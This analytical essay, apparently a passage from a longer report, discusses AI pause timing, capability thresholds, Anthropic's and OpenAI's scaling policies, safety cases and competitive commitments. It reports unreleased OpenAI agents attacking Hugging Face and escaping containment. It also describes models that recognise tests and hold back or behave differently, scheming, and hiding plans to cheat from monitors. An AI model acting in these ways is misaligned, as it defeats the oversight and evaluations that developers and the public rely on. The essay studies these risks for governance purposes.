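In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky rejects that comparison. He and Nate Soares advocate a global ban but hope for superintelligence eventually, and they say the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do it properly. Bostrom's later calculations allow for such a delay. If safety research reduces the risk in the meantime, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting barely reduces the risk.

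Bostrom's simplest timing model overstates how many people would die during a short wait, though. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so a life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die annually. He also cites the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year of waiting has to cut that risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but only by about 0.6 points at the actual rate. The difference shrinks for waits of several decades, since the people now alive will be older and more of them will die each year.

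A more elaborate version addresses the objection that people learn by building. Before AGI, by which Bostrom roughly means AI that can do what people can, safety researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly. Bostrom assumes that progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about a year, before returns diminish. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan also assumes that a finished system is safe to keep before it is deployed, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. If most of the learning does come after training, the best time for a delay is between training and wide use, provided that the developer can contain the model.

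Bostrom also compares a fixed delay with a policy that responds to safety tests. The tests he imagines cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify a terrible system. Unlike a fixed delay, the policy leads to an early launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. It works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The analysis so far counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only them is the correct moral view. Giving weight to future generations usually makes extinction look much worse, and in Jones's model the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. But if AI also reduces death rates, every future generation lives longer too, and Jones finds that extinction risks of up to about 90% can be acceptable.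 He doubts whether such calculations capture what people care about, since they treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population.

This also doesn't mean that developers should decide for themselves when to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

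### The case against delay

The most serious harm from waiting is death. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 5 million a month. If advanced AI would eventually prevent most of those deaths, and a month's delay now would push back everything afterwards by a month, then the delay would result in several million more deaths. This holds even if clinical trials take years, because the trials would also start later. Bostrom adds that the harm falls mostly on the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least time to wait and the most to gain. A delay that a healthy 25-year-old barely notices may be fatal to someone with cancer, a difference that is lost in averages.

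But the calculation assumes that a delay in AI delays cures by the same amount. If one developer skips one model, that may not delay any cure, if existing models can do the work or something other than AI is the slow step. A general halt lasting years would be much more likely to delay cures by its full length. The benefits also count only to the extent that AI turns out well, and a developer that hastened a catastrophe would kill the same patients. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he is 65.

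Delay can also have effects that outlast it. Bostrom's examples include a recession that leaves people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over resources, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent without anyone deciding it should. Delay would also prolong the period in which people face the dangers of existing AI without better AI to defend them. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that legal threats drive away innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

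Option value helps explain why investors might leave. Fisher shows that the formula for deciding whether to preserve a wilderness also applies to a company deciding whether to build a factory. If a government halts AI development for an uncertain period, investors also have a reason to wait until they know what it will allow. A short delay with a fixed end gives them much less reason to wait, so uncertainty about when a delay will end may do more damage than its length.

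The last major objection is that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a rule stops developers from training more capable models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving training methods. When the rule ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once. If the compute available for the largest training run tripled every year (another invented number), the first run after a two-year pause would be nine times as large as the last one before it. Nobody would have seen the milder failures of a model in between. Bostrom argues that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress because society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, which nobody can then govern.

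This is a good argument against a badly designed pause, but a weaker one against delay in general. The jump would at most bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, so the dangerous level would arrive no earlier and defenders would have had the extra time. A rule could also limit how much larger each new model may be after the pause, although developers with idle chips would press hard to remove the limit.

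The objection also conflicts with the worry about investment. Chips pile up only if investors keep paying for them, so if the money leaves, the jump will be smaller, and opponents of delay can't fully count both harms. Better training methods are a bigger problem because they are easy to store and hard for outsiders to see. A rule that stopped large training runs but left research alone would let these methods accumulate. A rule that also restricted the use of AI in research would slow this, but it would slow some safety research too.

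## Capability thresholds

A general delay holds back safe AI models along with dangerous ones. A capability threshold instead lets a developer keep scaling until a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, at which point the developer must add safeguards or stop. The rule places little burden on developers while models are harmless, but it protects people only if the developer notices in time that a model has reached that level.

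### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer sets a capability threshold by naming a threat and then describing the ability that would make it much worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a threshold named CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

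Capability thresholds are hard to define without leaving room for argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's thresholds, argues that the one for biology and chemistry does not specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks only if it can automate them, but it could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything.

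Next the developer tests the model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic first did a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this standard if automated tests showed progress equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic ran the full set of tests only if the model met at least one of these conditions.

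Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, which developers call elicitation. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

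Because tests miss things and models keep improving, the developer needs a safety margin. One kind is a gap between a model's capabilities and the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a gap large enough that a model that passed its tests would still be below the threshold after being scaled up sixfold. A year later, Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a gap with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish one.

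The other kind of margin is a rule that a developer must treat a model as past a threshold when in doubt. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to do this if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly counts a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as past a threshold merely because it could not rule that out.

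The last element is the consequence of reaching the threshold, usually a set of safeguards and sometimes a halt. Anthropic had to protect a model that reached CBRN-3 against misuse and theft before deploying it. If Anthropic could not do so at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

The rule about doubt puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an avoidance-first rule would, but it does not require the developer to show that anyone needs the model.

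### Capability and risk

CBRN-3 describes what a model can do without specifying how much harm would follow, whereas a risk threshold limits the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries set specific numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

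A number of this kind would define "acceptable" in the third condition of an avoidance-first rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that society will accept a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the annual chance of a certain kind of attack. If 100 people a year would attempt it, and a new model raised each person's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, the annual chance would rise by about 0.1 points, ten times the limit. The developer would need safeguards that blocked the model's help in nine cases out of ten. If 1,000 people a year would attempt it, the safeguards would have to work in 99 cases out of 100.

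Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to rely on risk thresholds alone, because nobody knows whether the right figure is 100 or 1,000. They recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep risk within it, and make its decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold.

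They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Capability tests create the same incentive, since a developer can get a low score by doing a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities. But an outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test, whereas an estimate of how many people want to commit mass murder is much harder to check.

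The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder measure, training compute. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and imposes stricter duties on their providers. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to select models for closer examination. But a developer knows the figure before pretraining starts, when there is no model to test.

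### The thresholds developers use

These rules change often. Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, shifted the focus somewhat from capability to risk by introducing reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research, which readers had found ambiguous. A model crosses it if AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

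OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI was still using the existing levels on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cyberattack.

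OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers, among other risks, a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, describes Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, internal governance bodies review and approve a response plan.

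| Developer and document | What triggers it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress; a model helps to produce novel chemical or biological weapons | Deployed models, through published risk reports; Anthropic may also pause development whenever it sees fit |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), High | A model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Deployment |
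| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Critical | A model could open new routes to severe harm | Development as well as deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers of ability in cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control | External deployment; internal use in some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A model reaches an alert threshold | Mainly deployment; in some cases training |

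Thresholds that take effect at deployment would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added a threshold that applies before deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), new monitoring rules cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% more computing on top of the activity being monitored.

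This threshold is defined by a model that people already know rather than by a weapon or task. It is easier to apply than CBRN-3, but it also covers many models that may be harmless.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uses of doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold for CBRN weapons, so it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. ASL-3 requires deployment defences that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection of the model's weights against theft by anyone other than states. Anthropic's plans for the misuse defences, described in October 2024, included vetting customers who needed looser restrictions, programs that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for subtler misuse, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions.

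Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was able to help someone make a weapon. It could act without proof because a false alarm would mean only some unnecessary safeguards. If the threshold had required a halt, a false alarm would have meant losing a product, and the company's staff would have had a strong reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold. A developer can therefore set a wide safety margin much more easily when crossing a threshold leads to safeguards than when it leads to a stop.

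The safeguards can also change. Version 2.2 took effect in the same month and narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements, which Anthropic called a minor revision. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

A similar doubt had a different result in February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had dealt with them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder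 and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

In addition to making that judgement, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The report covered some of the same material as an affirmative case, so the practical difference may have been small. But under the rule about doubt, a developer that can barely rule out a threshold is close to having to treat it as crossed, and here the developer itself decided whether it had to. Version 3.0 replaced the policy two weeks later.

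Anthropic's earlier biological threshold, CBRN-3, was about helping people with little expertise, whereas the one it rewrote in May 2026 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic said it made the revision to track the threat it was worried about more closely. A developer may revise a threshold to correct a mistake or to keep a model from reaching it, and readers can judge which only if they can see the old and new texts. Anthropic publishes comparisons of most versions of its policy.

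### Whether developers can measure in time

Version 2.2 let Anthropic rule out both of its thresholds for automated research just by finding that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so this check can no longer rule out either threshold. Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it stops distinguishing between them. The developer then has to build a harder test, which takes time, or fall back on judgement.

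Models also change a great deal between tests. Version 2.2 called for a full reassessment after six months even without a large jump in scores, and at the recent pace, the length of task models can complete more than triples in that time. Anthropic originally set the interval at three months but extended it after missing one deadline by three days, arguing that more time would produce better tests. Both choices are defensible, because a rushed test is more likely to miss an ability, but if testing is slow, the company is more likely to have already improved the model.

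The newer threshold for AI research is even harder to measure in time. Someone has to observe progress for a while to find out whether AI has doubled its rate, and meanwhile the company keeps using the models that may have caused the doubling. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from well below a factor of two to well above it, so METR could not tell whether the rate had doubled, even with access to internal data. The estimate also compared different periods, so it was not a direct test of the threshold.

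Harder tests do not help if a model recognises them and responds by following rules it would otherwise break or by performing below its ability. OpenAI's definitions include this problem. A model in the second of its three tiers for loss of control can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, so it could pass the tests meant to identify it. A clean result is therefore reassuring only if the developer has some other reason to think that the model is not changing its behaviour during tests.

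One partial remedy is to track whether models notice they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers do this and set levels at which such awareness blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would be a threshold for the reliability of the tests, so a developer could cross it even if the model were not dangerous.

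Another source of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. The company has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If an automated grader penalises a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

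On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed shared standards under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th word of a text of N words, then

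perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely words, and better models score lower. A developer can calculate perplexity throughout pretraining, long before there is a finished model that might recognise a test. Perplexity also keeps falling as models improve, so it saturates less easily than an exam.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report that InfoCom relays. Those techniques account for much of the recent progress. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is not tied to any particular threat, so someone would still have to work out which values are dangerous. It might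 serve as a better alarm than training compute, but it could not replace tests for specific abilities.

OpenAI suggests that the safeguards required at the first of these levels focus on whether people can monitor the model. This is sensible because most other evidence about a model depends on monitoring.

### Safety cases

When a developer can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to argue that a dangerous model is safe in its particular setting. A safety case makes that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries and treats them as a basis for deployment decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

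On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It therefore proposed requiring documentation that it hoped would become good enough to count as a safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

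The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out pretraining and, as The Indian Express points out, deployment. OpenAI's November post partly fills the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release.

The documentation has to cover three layers of protection: training that makes the model less inclined to misbehave, containment that limits what it can reach, and monitoring that catches what it does. The chance that all three fail depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the model tries to break out, a 1% chance that containment fails, and a 5% chance that monitoring misses the attempt. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.005%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to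 avoid the monitors, and if the failures coincide as often as they can, the chance is 1%, or 200 times as high. A good safety case would justify whichever assumption it makes. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on containment alone.

OpenAI also described who should check the argument, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to verify the claims. If someone discovers a new flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

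This is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. It is also closer to an avoidance-first rule, because a run stops unless someone shows it is safe enough.

### Westover's objections

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project blog, Westover (2026) rejects safety cases as the main way to slow AI down. He criticises a scheme in which a company must persuade outside auditors before it deploys a model. Under this scheme, if the auditors remain unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has answered their objections.

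He argues that this would act too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, even if he knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than he thinks. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, and if the company does stop, it may do so when nobody has planned for it, leaving countries too little time to coordinate. Westover adds that companies might release fewer models and avoid revealing tests, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

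OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, since they apply before and during reinforcement learning and not only at deployment. Reviewers could also insist that a case cover every ability the model might plausibly gain by the end of the run, which would add the kind of safety margin that thresholds need. But this would not control the overall pace, because each run could pass its own review while every company sped up.

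Theft is a harder problem. Westover points out that a company with poor security may lose its training methods to people who will use them harmfully, even if it never builds a dangerous model. A safety case can cover theft of the model, and Anthropic already made the security of weights a condition under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But a training method does not belong to any one model, so reviewing a single model is a poor way to protect it. Westover does not claim that weak security alone shows a pause is needed now, because better models might help companies secure their systems. He is right that the decision needs to take security into account, but a company would have to do that separately from its review of each model.

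His most important objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* discusses a target of 0.25% for existential risk and the possibility of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Suppose reviewers are 80% sure that a model is not scheming and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that scheming would certainly end in catastrophe. The odds of safety are then 4 to 1, and they would have to be 399 to 1 to meet the target. By Bayes' rule, the reviewers need evidence that is about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence, because a scheming model that recognised the tests would behave well too. According to the essay, even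 a ratio of 13 to 1 would be quite difficult to reach, in a scenario that is already very optimistic.

Westover expects reviewers to fill the gap with unprincipled judgement. The cases would be long and confusing, the pressure to continue would be strong, and companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

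The best reply is that the lack of a compelling case is a reason to refuse. If the burden of proof is on the developer and nobody knows how to meet it, strict reviewers would stop the run, which is the slowdown Westover wants. He allows for strict review, since he also worries that safety cases might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Whether reviewers are strict depends on who they are. OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes make it harder for a weak argument to pass unnoticed, but everyone with a veto works for the company, and some of them are responsible for its research.

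For now, Westover would prefer blunt limits, such as keeping recent models out of AI research or capping the computing power used for it, because officials could enforce them without agreeing on how dangerous any model is. He still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, and wants researchers to turn it into a proper science. The two approaches serve different purposes, and a government could require both. A limit on pace would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment in July, but a safety case would at least have required someone to explain beforehand what would happen if they got out.

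## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A threshold or a safety case can oblige one developer to stop while its rivals carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by making some of their promises depend on what other developers do. The exact condition matters a great deal, and three kinds of promise are easy to confuse:

- an unconditional promise: "we stop if our model is dangerous";
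- a leader's promise: "we stop if our model is dangerous and we are ahead";
- a reciprocal promise: "we stop if the others stop".

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help novices make biological weapons, but its safeguards are not ready. The company's obligations depend on what it has promised and what its closest rival does.

| The closest rival | Unconditional promise | Leader's promise | Reciprocal promise |
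|---|---|---|---|
| is a year behind and still scaling | Must stop | Must stop | May continue |
| is level and still scaling | Must stop | May continue | May continue |
| is level and has stopped | Must stop | Must stop if the rival's halt puts the company ahead | Must stop |

When the rival is level and still scaling, which is the case developers worry about most, only the unconditional promise has any effect. If both companies had made a leader's promise, both would carry on, since neither is ahead. The reciprocal promise lets a company with a year's lead continue with a dangerous model because nobody else has stopped. It could also stop a company whose model was harmless, since it applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

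### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic initially made a nearly unconditional promise to pause training. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

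Anthropic's scaling policy has always included an exception to its restrictions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was on track to do so soon, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

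At the front of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote contained an exception.

Anthropic removed that description in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by states moved from its own commitments to the recommendations. As Williams and Freund point out, the starting point has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

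An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), here in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains the promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
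- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises cover fewer cases than they seem to. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research, so none of them would require the company in the table to delay over its biological weapons problem. (Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 safeguards for such a model, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would pause if it could not keep them.) In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model has not crossed the research threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes,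 leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Delaying also uses up a company's lead, so a company three months ahead would delay for at most about three months, however dangerous its model was.

Under the new promises, Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Uncertainty therefore now favours scaling, whereas under version 2.2 it was a reason to add safeguards.

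Later amendments changed little of this and created no duty to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. The July text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

### Reasons and objections

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe, so it could make only a weak public case for others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says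 it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

None of those reasons is enough to justify dropping the promise to pause. An unconditional promise is meant to make the company stop if the necessary safeguards are impossible. The case for dropping it depends on what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet and describes the change as preparation.

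In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting that it was not going to keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future. Williams and Freund agree that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

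How fair this is depends on which text people had read. In 2023, the exception was so narrow that a reader could reasonably treat the promise as unconditional. After October 2024, a careful reader could have found the wider exception, though Anthropic's summary gave no reason to look for it. Part of the dispute is about whether it is acceptable for a company to qualify its most prominent safety promise in a footnote. This is legal, but a company that does it can't expect people to take its next prominent promise at face value.

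Williams and Freund also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious, whereas a report describing high risk and justifying going ahead will attract much less attention. Other companies may weaken their promises without copying the new reports and public safety goals. Those goals are not binding, and Anthropic judges its own progress. It marked one as complete in October 2026, ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them.

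In the end, Williams and Freund defend the rewrite. Anthropic could have honoured the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote, which would have given the company a reason to claim that it was adding little risk. They think it better to drop the promise openly and add other measures. They also say they never thought a pause was likely. That makes the loss smaller, but it is discouraging because this was the industry's best-known voluntary promise.

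Developers still make some unconditional statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. OpenAI would give up superintelligence rather than sacrifice human control to build it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Neither statement includes a test for when the company would have to act on it.

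### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

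Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. It is still narrower than Anthropic's footnote was. A rival must have released a system, so OpenAI cannot point to something a competitor may be building in secret. The public acknowledgement would also let outsiders object. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the word "meaningfully" gives it wide discretion.

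The clause is probably still in force, but the evidence is indirect. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it was still applying the framework's levels to its Astra model. By then it was preparing a new version, which may change or remove the clause.

### Marginal risk

Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other developers' models. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar one inconveniences honest customers without protecting anyone.

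Every developer can reason this way at once. Suppose that either of two models from different developers would give a terrorist group a 2% chance of success in a given year, and the group needs only one of them. With both on the market, withdrawing only one would leave the risk at 2%, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. The public still faces the 2% risk, and neither developer accounts for it.

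OpenAI's rule allows it to loosen safeguards only after a rival has released a system. This makes a round of loosening less likely to start, because some developer has to go first without a rival's release to justify it. Once one has, all the others can loosen theirs. OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, but the minimum this sets depends on the least careful company. Small adjustments can also add up. If five developers each accept an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points because they consider it too small to matter, the total is one percentage point.

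The argument that a rival has already created the risk is weaker for loss of control than for misuse. If each of two models has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. The second developer adds nearly 2 percentage points of risk, so it can't use the first developer's model as an excuse.

Anthropic restricts its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report justifying the decision. The report must compare the company's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. These rules are useful, but they all operate inside the company.

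Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But a rival's risk is unavoidable only if the rival would scale regardless of what Anthropic did. If the rival would have held back if Anthropic had, it is a mistake to count its risk as part of the background. Whether companies would hold back in return is a question for game theory.

### A game with two developers

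Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to scale or hold back. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B holds back | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A scales** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by scaling whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B scales. The same is true for B, so both scale and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

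An unconditional promise by A to hold back does not help. B knows this, so it scales and gets 4, while A gets 0. A has given up its only means of influencing B, the threat to scale as well.

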